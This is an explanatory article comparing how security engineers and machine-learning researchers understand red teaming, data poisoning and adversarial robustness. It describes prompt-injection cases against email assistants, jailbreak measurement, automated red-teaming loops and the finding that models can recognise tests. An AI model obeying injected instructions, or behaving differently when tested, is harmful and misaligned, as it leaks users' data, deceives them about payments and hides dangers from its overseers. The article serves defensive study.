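# Red teaming, adversarial robustness and data poisoning: what the terms mean in security and in machine learning

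## The two communities and the parts of a threat model

Red teaming, adversarial robustness and data poisoning all concern people who deliberately try to make a computer system fail. Roughly, red teaming means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working while an attacker chooses the inputs. Data poisoning is an attack on the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Security engineers, who protect computers, networks and organisations against intruders, and machine-learning researchers, who build and study the models, use all three terms. The two groups agree on these rough definitions, but they often differ, without noticing, over who the attacker is, what the attacker can see and change, and how many resources an attack may use.

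### Training, deployment and what an attack damages

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, a developer supplies examples, commonly each with its correct answer (its label), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to minimise a measure of error. During deployment, the finished model receives new, unlabelled inputs and produces predictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by these two stages. During training, an attacker might control some of the data, labels, parameters or code. After deployment, the attacker has to work on the finished model, by choosing its inputs or by querying it and studying the answers.

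A hypothetical company runs two models on its email. The first is a filter that sorts incoming messages into spam and legitimate mail. Employees report messages that the filter has misclassified, and the company retrains it on those reports every weekend. The second is an assistant built on a large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The assistant reads the messages that the filter lets through, summarises them, answers questions about them and can send replies. An outside supplier trained the assistant, and the company never retrains it.

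Security engineers describe the damage from an attack with a triad of properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information receive it, integrity means that nobody alters it improperly, and availability means that legitimate users can access it when they need it. The company loses confidentiality if the assistant sends the payroll file to a stranger, and availability if the filter throws away customers' orders. The definition of integrity is harder to apply. A spammer who rewords an advertisement until the filter passes it has altered nothing that belongs to the company, yet Vassilev and colleagues count this as an integrity violation because the attacker has made the model's predictions serve the attacker's purpose. They also point out that machine-learning researchers tend to write "privacy" where security taxonomies have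 "confidentiality", and that "privacy" then covers both theft of the model and leaks of its training data.

### Who could attack the mail system

The most ordinary attacker is a spammer outside the company who wants messages delivered. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's work against abuse, describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments. The spammer added an invisible first attachment full of reputable web domains to fool the filter. Attacks of this kind on a deployed model are called evasion, and the altered message is an adversarial example.

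A more patient spammer targets the weekend retraining. According to Bursztein, advanced groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Anyone can open a Gmail account, but the same attack on the company requires control of employees' accounts. An outsider without one can do less, but can still get chosen words into the training data under the label "spam" by sending mail that employees are bound to report. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with access to only 1 percent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. A more focused version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving specific messages, which a rival bidder for a contract might want to do.

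Outsiders can also target the assistant. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. It receives the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so a sentence in the email can act as a command. This is called prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a real case that the security company Barracuda analysed. The emails carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how large the campaign was.

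Researchers have gone further under controlled conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's documents. Without anyone clicking anything, one email from outside could make Copilot fetch internal data and encode it in a web request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 on a ten-point severity scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw and knows of no customers harmed by it, so the case shows that the attack was possible but doesn't establish whether criminals ever used it.

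That leaves the supplier. An employee there, or an intruder, could change the assistant's parameters or code before the company ever receives it.

### The five parts of a threat model

Whether the mail system is secure depends on which of these people one has in mind, and a threat model specifies them. NIST's glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) says that security engineers have no single procedure for this in practice. They consider who might want to abuse the system, what those people are capable of, how they might do it and how bad the result would be.

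Machine-learning researchers have tended to write a threat model as a list of assumptions. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat attack and defence as a two-player game and add who moves first. Evtimov and colleagues add cost, an old concern of security engineering. Together these make five parts: goal, knowledge, access, budget and order of moves. They might read as follows for three of the attackers on the mail system.

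| | Spammer | Poisoner of the reports | Prompt injector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get any advertisement delivered | Make the filter pass next month's spam | Obtain confidential mail |
| Knowledge | How such filters generally work | That the filter retrains on reports | Which assistant the company uses |
| Access | The text of the spammer's own emails | Several employees' accounts | The text of the injector's own emails |
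| Budget | Millions of cheap messages | A few weeks of false reports | A few carefully written messages |
| Order of moves | After one retraining, before the next | Before the retraining | After the supplier has released the assistant |

Changing any one row can reverse the conclusion about whether a system is secure. A spammer who is content to get any message past the filter has an easier job than one who must deliver a particular message, and a filter could stop the second for months but fail against the first within an hour. The terms for goals also vary between papers. Gilmer and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if the attacker needs one specific wrong answer, such as a model labeling a cat as a dog. Biggio and Roli call it "targeted" if the attacker cares about particular samples or users, and they treat the choice of wrong answer separately. A spam filter has only two possible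 answers, so Gilmer and colleagues' distinction disappears, but Biggio and Roli's still applies.

The attacker's knowledge has the most settled vocabulary of any part of a threat model. Biggio and Roli write it as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the set of features the model uses, f the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and w the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A gray-box attacker typically knows X and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it, and then tries the attacks that worked on the substitute against the real system. A spammer who can buy the same commercial filter as the target company is in roughly this position. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows something. For example, anyone attacking a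 malware detector needs to know whether it inspects a program's code or watches the program run, because padding the file with code that never executes doesn't affect a detector that only watches the program run.

Network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in, show how much this assumption matters. Many published attacks on them use the model's gradients, calculations that show which small changes to an input would move the output most. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) objects that a real intruder cannot see the gradients and that outsiders normally cannot query such a detector at all. On that view, most defences against gradient attacks use substantial resources to stop an attacker who does not exist. The detectors can still be attacked, and the same paper regards blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model,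 as the practical danger. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests differently, as a way to measure a system against the worst case.

Access covers what the attacker can change. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) observes that the spam literature let the attacker rewrite every character of an email if necessary, whereas later work on adversarial examples would allow perhaps a few characters. A filter that withstands every three-character edit passes under the later rule, but this is little evidence that it would stop a spammer who can rewrite the whole email and needs only to keep the sales pitch intelligible.

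The budget part of a threat model covers what an attack costs and whether it is worth it to the attacker. Security engineers call this the work factor, after a principle Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. The principle is that, since perfect protection is usually impossible, defenders should make attacks cost more than they bring in. Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of every component. A weakness is therefore far more serious in a system that allows unlimited free retries than in one that locks the attacker out after several bad inputs. Attackers respond to such limits by buying more attempts. Bursztein attributes the brisk black-market trade in accounts and internet addresses largely to the limits companies place on each one.

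The order of moves matters because whoever goes second can react. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker must commit first, because the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. A defender who goes first has to withstand any attack that follows. In practice, spam is a repeated game in which each side reacts to the other. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then added visual noise to defeat the software. The company's weekly retraining lets it respond to such changes with a delay of at most seven days. Retraining also makes poisoning possible, because the filter learns from reports that an attacker can corrupt.

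*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) specifies all five parts for a simulated mail assistant much like the company's. The attackers' goal was to make the assistant send an email its user hadn't asked for. The 839 participants knew how the defences worked, but not the assistant's exact instructions or the names of its tools. They could supply only the subject and body of an email, and could not see the assistant's output, but they learned which stages each attempt had passed. Failed attempts carried no penalty. The organisers set the defences first, then strengthened them before a second round. The contest produced 208,095 distinct prompts, and the organisers later replayed attacks from it on other models, including Meta SecAlign, which was specially trained to resist prompt injection. Against SecAlign, 32 percent of the contest attacks succeeded, compared with fewer than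 5 percent of attacks on older benchmarks, which rely on a few hundred attacks built from templates. Participants had written the contest attacks against other models, so people working directly on SecAlign might well have done better.

### Security and safety

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes security from safety by the direction of harm. Security protects a system from its surroundings, often from hostile people in them, while safety protects human lives, the natural environment and property from the system. Security engineers therefore list threats, which are events that could damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Safety engineers list hazards, which are conditions in which the system could do harm, and rate each by its severity and probability.

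A hazard requires neither an attacker nor a malfunction. Khlaaf insists that a safety analysis must include the harm a system does while meeting its specification. Suppose the assistant is instructed to keep summaries to two lines, and it drops the warning from a message about a faulty product. Nobody attacked the assistant, and it did as its designers intended. For this reason, Khlaaf objects when AI developers borrow the term "red teaming" from security for what is mostly a search for hazards.

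This distinction is hard to maintain when an attack on the system also harms people outside it. In one of Barracuda's examples, reported by Mascellino, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to announce a change in a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. The vendor, who has no connection with the assistant, goes unpaid. Khlaaf accounts for such cases by allowing that a threat can be a kind of hazard. Vassilev and colleagues instead broaden the security side. For generative models, they add misuse to the triad as another kind of violation, which covers attacks that get around a developer's restrictions on harmful use. In such an attack, a paying customer may harm someone who has never used the model.

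### Two lines of research

The study of attacks on learning systems began with spam. Biggio and Roli date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear classifier while leaving the message readable. Such a classifier in effect adds up a score for each word. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues published a taxonomy of attacks at training time and at test time. Other researchers studied malware and intrusion detectors, and the first poisoning attacks came out of the same security work, which was concerned with real adversaries who had something to sell or steal.

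The second line started in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a deep neural network labelled correctly, changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and got different labels. Many papers followed, and many of them presented resistance to tiny changes as a security property. Biggio and Roli complained that the newcomers were treating 2014 as the start of the field and rediscovering things it already knew. Serban and colleagues made a similar complaint. They also questioned the emphasis on tiny changes, because in most deployments no person is checking the inputs and the model does not distinguish a small change from a large one. Evtimov and colleagues reached much the same view from their work on deployed systems, where most of the relevant attackers could not make pixel-level changes and had no reason to keep their changes small.

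The two lines of research have since merged in places, especially in work on language models, but they have not settled on shared terms. Vassilev and colleagues put the literature on adversarial machine learning at more than 11,000 references between 2021 and July 2024, and still found "notable differences in terminology" between the communities.

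## Red teaming in cybersecurity: acting as an adversary against an organisation

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term "red teaming" to American war games that set "blue teams" against enemy "red teams". During the Cold War, officers on the red team usually played the Soviet side and had to plan as a Soviet commander would. From the early 1970s, the US military applied much the same idea to its computers, using "tiger teams" to try to break into machines that many users shared. In computer security today, a red team is a group of people with offensive hacking skills who attack an organisation with its permission.

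NIST's glossary gives two standard US government definitions, one for a red team and one for a red team exercise. The *red team* entry comes from CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, which covers the government's most sensitive systems. It describes a group that has permission to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" in order to test an organisation's security posture, meaning the overall state of its defences. The *red team exercise* entry comes from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. It describes "a simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes" under realistic conditions. The exercise should assess the organisation as well as its systems.

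In both definitions, somebody plays an adversary. A tester who works through a list of every known weakness in a server is not red teaming in this sense, because the tester isn't playing an adversary. The CNSSI 4009 definition is stricter on this point because the team must emulate what a potential adversary could do. Security engineers call this adversary emulation. The team picks an attacker who might plausibly target the organisation and copies that attacker's methods, many of which are listed in the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK.

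Both definitions also make the target an organisation rather than a single program. Suppose the company with the spam filter and the email assistant hires a red team to steal its payroll file. The team could hide instructions for the assistant in an email. It could also phone the help desk and ask for a password reset, or follow an employee into the building and plug a device into the network. If the phone call works, the team may never test the assistant, and the company would not find out whether it is vulnerable to prompt injection.

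The exercise also tests the defenders, known as the blue team. Under CNSSI 4009, a red team should show both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders in their normal working environment. No company can keep every intruder out, so it needs to know whether its staff would notice one and how quickly they would respond. NIST also describes a neutral white team, which helps set the rules of the exercise and referees it.

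### Scans, penetration tests and bug bounties

Companies have cheaper ways than red teaming to look for weaknesses. In a vulnerability scan, software checks a list of machines for known problems, such as missing updates. In a penetration test, people exploit the weaknesses they find to prove that an attacker could use them. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a company's products. These methods differ from a red team exercise in scope, what the defenders know and what counts as success.

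| | Scope | What the defenders know | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Every machine on a list | Everything, since they usually run the scan | A complete list of known weaknesses |
| Penetration test | Usually one system or environment | Usually that a test is under way | Proof that an attacker could exploit particular weaknesses |
| Bug bounty | The products the company has listed | That anyone may be testing at any time | A valid report of a new flaw |
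| Red team exercise | The whole organisation, including its staff and buildings | Nothing, apart from a few people who manage the test | For the red team, reaching an agreed objective; for the defenders, catching the team |

A scan or a penetration test can find far more weaknesses than a red team, which needs only one route to its objective and may ignore the rest. It makes sense to do these cheaper tests first, because if a red team gets in through a missing update, the company learns little that a scan would not have shown. Confusingly, NIST's glossary also uses "blue team" for a group that reviews a customer's network for weaknesses in cooperation with the customer. Such a group often works before a red team arrives, so that the network is as secure as possible when the attack begins.

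### The testing duty for European banks

The European Union requires its most important financial firms to undergo red team exercises and sets unusually detailed rules for them. The requirement comes from *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds the binding details. Both follow TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a method the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), is a much longer guide to carrying out the tests and is not legally binding.

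DORA requires "threat-led penetration testing", which, despite its name, is a red team exercise under the definitions above. According to the Commission's regulation, conventional penetration tests often examine one system in isolation and don't assess a targeted attack on a whole firm.

The duty covers banks that regulators have designated systemically important, central securities depositories, central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets), and the largest trading venues and insurers. It also covers payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. National or European authorities can exempt any of these firms if its importance and technological risks don't justify a test, and they can add others. The ECB decides which of the large banks it supervises directly must run a test. According to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation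 Guide* (2025), the banks it identifies must do so at least every three years, although the ECB can change the frequency.

The threat scenarios come from a threat intelligence provider, a specialist firm that studies attackers and their methods. The bank must hire this provider from outside. The large banks under direct ECB supervision must also hire an external red team. Other firms can use their own employees if the authority approves, but they must use external testers at least once in every three tests. The ECB prefers external testers because employees already know what the firm can detect, while a real intruder would have to find out.

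### An engagement from start to finish

A test starts when the authority notifies the bank, which then has up to six months to prepare. A small control team of bank staff manages the test in secret. It writes a scope document that lists the bank's critical functions, such as making payments, and the systems that support each one. For every system, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the red team to reach. A flag might be to read confidential records (confidentiality), alter a payment (integrity) or gain the ability to shut down a service (availability).

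The control team and the testers also agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do, which systems they may touch and whom they should call if something goes wrong. The attack takes place on live systems that customers depend on, and a careless tester could crash them. Testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions, make uncontrolled changes to data, or bribe, threaten or blackmail employees. The control team can stop the test at any time. It must also include people at the top of the bank's chain for reporting incidents, who can step in before anyone calls the police if the blue team discovers the attack.

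**Threat intelligence.** The threat intelligence provider then spends about four weeks looking at the bank as an attacker would. It searches for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, web domains that resemble the bank's own, and revealing posts by employees on social media. It also studies which criminals or states might want to attack the bank, and why. Its report profiles those attackers and proposes scenarios that each follow an attack from start to finish. The head of the control team chooses at least three. Under the ECB's framework, one must involve damage to availability, one to integrity and one to confidentiality.

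At most one scenario can depart from known threats, for example to try a technique that the provider expects attackers to adopt. Even in the other scenarios, the ECB asks testers to combine methods from several relevant attackers rather than re-enact a past attack exactly, and to keep alternatives ready in case the first method fails. Testers therefore emulate an attacker's aims and style of working, but improvise when they meet an obstacle, as a competent attacker would.

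The red team turns the scenarios into a test plan, which usually takes two or three weeks. The plan sets out the expected route to each flag, a timetable, and the techniques the testers may and may not use. The control team and the authority must both approve it.

**Reconnaissance, entry and pursuit of the objective.** The attack must last at least 12 weeks. The testers begin with reconnaissance, studying the bank's staff, buildings and technology in detail so that they can choose targets and prepare their tools. Next they try to get in, perhaps with a deceptive email or through a flaw in an internet-facing program. If they succeed, they gain a foothold, such as control of one employee's computer, which is seldom of much use on its own. From there they move between internal systems, using each new password or permission to reach the next machine, until they reach the system that holds the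 flag. They log everything they do and report to the control team and the authority every week.

Testers often get stuck because they have a few months, a fixed fee and laws to obey, whereas a real attacker might prepare for longer and be willing to bribe someone. To make up for this, the control team can give the testers a "leg-up", such as a working account or a description of an internal system. The ECB advises against handing over the flag itself or switching off security controls. If an employee spots the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing that it is a test. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can continue the exercise together openly, which is called purple teaming. One form is "catch-and-release", where the defenders detect the testers and then let them resume.

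The control team tells the blue team that the attack was a test only after it ends. The red team then has four weeks to write a report on the routes it tried, the flags it reached and missed, the leg-ups it received and the root causes of its successes. The blue team then writes its own report, comparing each step of the attack with what it detected and what its logs recorded. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both teams must review it together step by step. They also hold a purple team session on questions that the test left open, where they can try attacks that the red team had no time for.

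The testers remove any malicious software they installed, and the bank writes a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible, an expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. The bank must submit this plan and a summary of the test within eight weeks of the authority accepting the two teams' reports. A bank that uses all the time allowed for preparation and reporting will spend more than a year on the whole process, even with the shortest permitted attack. This helps to explain why tests are normally three years apart.

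### What a result establishes

If the red team reaches a flag, the bank has a record of every step of a route that worked. This is strong evidence of a weakness, because the testers exploited it on the real systems against defenders who didn't know about the test. It doesn't show that criminals are likely to take the same route. Closing that route also may not protect the flag, because the testers had no reason to look for another once the first had worked.

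Leg-ups change what a successful test shows. Suppose the testers spend five weeks failing to get into the bank, the control team gives them an employee's account, and they reach the payment system two days later. The test has shown that an intruder with such an account could do great damage, but not that an outsider could obtain one. The five weeks of failure are some evidence that an outsider could not. A summary that reported only that the testers reached the payment system would mislead the bank's directors, so the reports have to list every leg-up.

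Failure to reach a flag is harder to interpret. The defences may have held, or the testers may have run out of time, chosen a poor route or needed a method that the rules forbade. CSET notes that red teaming a language model can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there isn't one, and the same applies to testing a bank. The blue team's report helps to distinguish between these explanations. If the defenders noticed the first deceptive email within an hour and blocked each later attempt, the bank has good evidence that it can handle an attacker of that kind. If the testers got lost in the network and nobody noticed them for 12 weeks, the missed flag is only weak evidence that the defences work.

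Secrecy also affects a test's results. According to the Commission's regulation, security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which would make the bank look better defended than it is on an ordinary day. Under the ECB's framework, the authority can refuse to recognise a test whose secrecy has been compromised.

The ECB does not grade these tests as pass or fail, and describes them as snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments. At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and a bank can receive one even if the testers captured every flag. It must also list any critical functions that were in scope but that the testers did not attack, because the chosen scenarios may not lead to all of them.

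## Red teaming in AI: searching for inputs that make a model misbehave

An AI red team usually attacks a model, or a product built around one, rather than a whole organisation. It searches for inputs that make the system do something it should not, such as disclose a confidential document or explain how to build a weapon. The official US definition dates from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which testers often carry out in a controlled environment and with the developers. According to the order, dedicated red teams using "adversarial methods" do most of this work. The flaws it lists are harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

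A January 2025 order refers to Biden's order as revoked (Federal Register, 2025), but NIST's glossary still uses part of its definition. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which comes from the software security guide SP 800-218A, repeats the first sentence of that definition word for word. It omits the rest, including every mention of adversarial methods, harmful outputs and misuse. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as structured testing, "often adopting adversarial methods", and include undesirable behaviour and possible misuse among the flaws, but they don't mention a controlled environment or developers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. It is the only one of the four to mention inputs, saying that AI red teams "often search for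 inputs that induce undesirable behaviour".

CNSSI 4009 requires a cyber red team to emulate a potential adversary, but none of these four definitions requires an AI red team to emulate anyone. Two of them mention "adversarial methods", but the phrase describes how testers work rather than whom they imitate, and both definitions treat such methods as usual rather than compulsory. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noticed this in the executive order's definition, which it considered broader than the usual security definition. Bengio and colleagues cover simulated cyberattacks in a separate glossary entry, on penetration testing.

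The AI definitions also don't mention any defenders, whereas a bank's red team exercise tests whether employees notice an intruder. The executive order and SP 800-218A mention only the developers, who often help with the testing. Keeping the test secret from staff therefore matters less, but the model itself may recognize that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

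The AI definitions cover some findings that a cyber red team would ignore, such as the email assistant leaving out a warning about a faulty product, which is undesirable behaviour, or an employee persuading it to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, which is misuse. They don't cover a stranger getting the payroll file by phoning the help desk, because no AI system was involved.

### Expert probing at Microsoft

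*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 published exercises and methods for AI red teaming. People carried out the attacks in 38 of them, and the other 190 were automated. The human exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and their participants ranged from casual online workers to licensed professionals.

In expert probing, a small team of specialists gets access to a system and a list of harms to look for. The team reports each failure it finds, the steps that produced it and an opinion on how serious it is. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Microsoft, which set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on older kinds of models. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more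 than 80 operations on over 100 products and increasingly looked for harmful content as well as security failures.

The team starts from a harm that could occur in real use and works backwards to its possible causes, as a bank's testers start from a flag. It then records the system, the "actor" it is playing, the techniques it used, the weakness and the impact. Microsoft's testers therefore do emulate someone, but the actor can be an ordinary user who means no harm. In one operation, they played a person in distress to see how a chatbot would respond to grief or talk of self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, then labelled the genders in 50 images per prompt by hand to look for stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when someone has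 worked to extract it, and they complain that most safety research assumes a hostile user.

They also found that simple attacks often worked as well as attacks that use gradients, and sometimes better. One model that accepts images and text usually refused illegal requests made in text, but was much easier to exploit through images. Other failures had little to do with the model. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that a video-processing product contained an outdated piece of ordinary software through which an attacker could have reached internal resources.

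Expert probing is good at finding failures that nobody has thought to measure. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, makes models easy to compare but covers only harms that its designers already knew about. When Microsoft's team wanted to know whether a language model could run a phone scam, no benchmark was available, so they connected the model to speech software and built a working demonstration.

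Red teaming's weakness is that a single failure is hard to interpret. A conventional security flaw usually works every time, and engineers can explain it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a dangerous answer once may not do so again. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that after finding a failure they may not know how likely it is, why it happened or which similar prompts would also work. People can also disagree over whether an answer was harmful. The team has needed outside experts to tell whether answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons were dangerous.

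Their paper doesn't report how many of the products failed or how badly, and the team chose the five case studies itself. The paper is good evidence of what red teaming involves, but readers can learn little from it about how safe Microsoft's products were.

### Public contests

Public contests open the search to anyone. One example, LLMail-Inject, had 839 participants and used a simulated mail assistant. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on another large competition, which concerned instructions hidden in the emails, documents and code that AI agents process. The paper's lead researchers work at Gray Swan AI, a security firm, and their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and British governments' AI institutes.

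The organisers supply the target systems, a list of goals, a way to score attempts and usually some prize money. They get thousands of attempts and a record of which ones worked, so the successful attacks can be replayed against later models. A crowd is also likely to try things that a small team with similar training would not.

However, if every goal earns the same prize, participants will crowd around the easy ones, and the hard goals may look safe because few people tried them. One participant who submits 5,000 near-identical failures can also lower the share of successful attempts without making the system any safer. A contest is therefore better for collecting attacks than for estimating how often a real attacker would succeed.

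### The automated loop

Most automated red teaming uses a loop of three models. The attacker model is given a goal and some instructions, and writes a prompt. The target model, the one being tested, answers it. The judge model scores how fully the answer meets the goal. The attacker uses the score to revise the prompt and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

Suppose the company wants to know whether its assistant will disclose salaries. On the first attempt, the assistant refuses, and the judge gives the attacker a score of 1 out of 10. On the sixth, the assistant reveals that a payroll file exists but not its contents, and the score rises to 4. On the eleventh, it quotes an employee's salary, and the score is 10. The company now has a working prompt and a record of the ten failed attempts. It can run the same loop overnight on hundreds of other goals, which no team of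 experts could do by hand.

Each of the three models can make the result misleading. The attacker might be weak or refuse to take part. Feffer and colleagues' attacker refused to write attacks with step-by-step reasoning on, so they had to switch it off. A low success rate may therefore be due to a weak attacker rather than a robust target. The target can be unrepresentative if the company tests the model alone but sells it with filters, a database and permission to send email.

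The judge can miss misbehaviour or report it where there is none, and the loop makes these errors worse, because an attacker that revises its prompts to get higher scores from the judge may end up exploiting them. Bullwinkel and colleagues find model judges adequate for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields. Someone who knows no chemistry can't tell whether a recipe would work, and a model judge may have the same trouble. Microsoft automates much of its testing with a tool called PyRIT, but people still choose which risks to test and examine the difficult answers.

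### What an attack success rate measures

Automated tests usually produce an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions drawn from these rates are unsound. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around a model's output restrictions.

In most studies, the "attack success rate" is the share of goals met rather than, as the name suggests, the share of attacks that succeed. Studies also differ over what counts as meeting a goal. Suppose a company tests its assistant on 50 goals with 20 attempts at each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 15 goals. The success rate is 3 percent if the company counts attempts and 30 percent if it counts goals with at least one success. Both figures are correct, but a director who sees one this year and the other next year will wrongly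 conclude that the assistant's resistance to attack has changed.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing attack success rates to comparing results in a medical trial. A trial can't show that a new treatment is better by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one. An attack success rate likewise estimates an underlying probability, and two rates are worth comparing only if the underlying probabilities are. To define that probability, researchers have to specify what counts as success, the range of goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's information and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. For the measurement to be valid, the goals and the judge used in the test must match the specification.

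One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues, who tested jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B, a language model from Meta. They reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own method and 31 percent for an established rival. For each goal, however, their method collected 392 responses and submitted the most promising one to the judge, whereas the rival method got a single response. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, 392 tries will produce at least one success about 98 percent of the time.

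Huang and colleagues had credited much of their success to changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 goals. A single response succeeded about 20 percent of the time under almost all settings. Greater randomness helped only when the attacker could keep the best of many responses.

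They then asked Llama 2 7B for harmful material 50 times per goal without any jailbreak, and succeeded at least once for 83 percent of the goals. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88 percent on the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the success of some elaborate methods comes from repeated attempts.

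**Goals.** A set of supposedly harmful requests may contain harmless ones. The earlier study used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' rules, including a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. It reported success rates above 80 percent on two OpenAI models in the "political activities" category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests. A model that answers most of these requests is not necessarily unsafe.

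**The judge.** It might seem enough to use the same judge for both systems, but a judge can be better at reading one system's answers than another's. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the test reports will on average be

tα + f(1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50 percent of the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80 percent of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, the judge correctly identifies 76 percent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16 percent of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. For the second, those figures are 90 and 30 percent, and the measured rate is 60 percent. The second system looks considerably less safe, although the two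 are equally vulnerable. This can happen in practice. Other researchers found that two judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

A comparison of two systems is therefore sound if the threat model, the goals and the number of attempts match and the judge makes the same kinds of error at about the same rate on both. If the error rates differ, researchers who have measured them can correct for the difference statistically. None of this applies to a red team that only wants examples of failure, since one real leak of a salary is a problem however rarely it happens.

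### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts matters so much because small chances accumulate. Suppose that each attempt on the company's assistant has a 1 percent chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. A single attempt fails with probability 0.99. All of 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In general, with K attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

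1 − (1 − p)^K.

At p = 1 percent, this gives about 10 percent for 10 attempts and more than 99 percent for 500.

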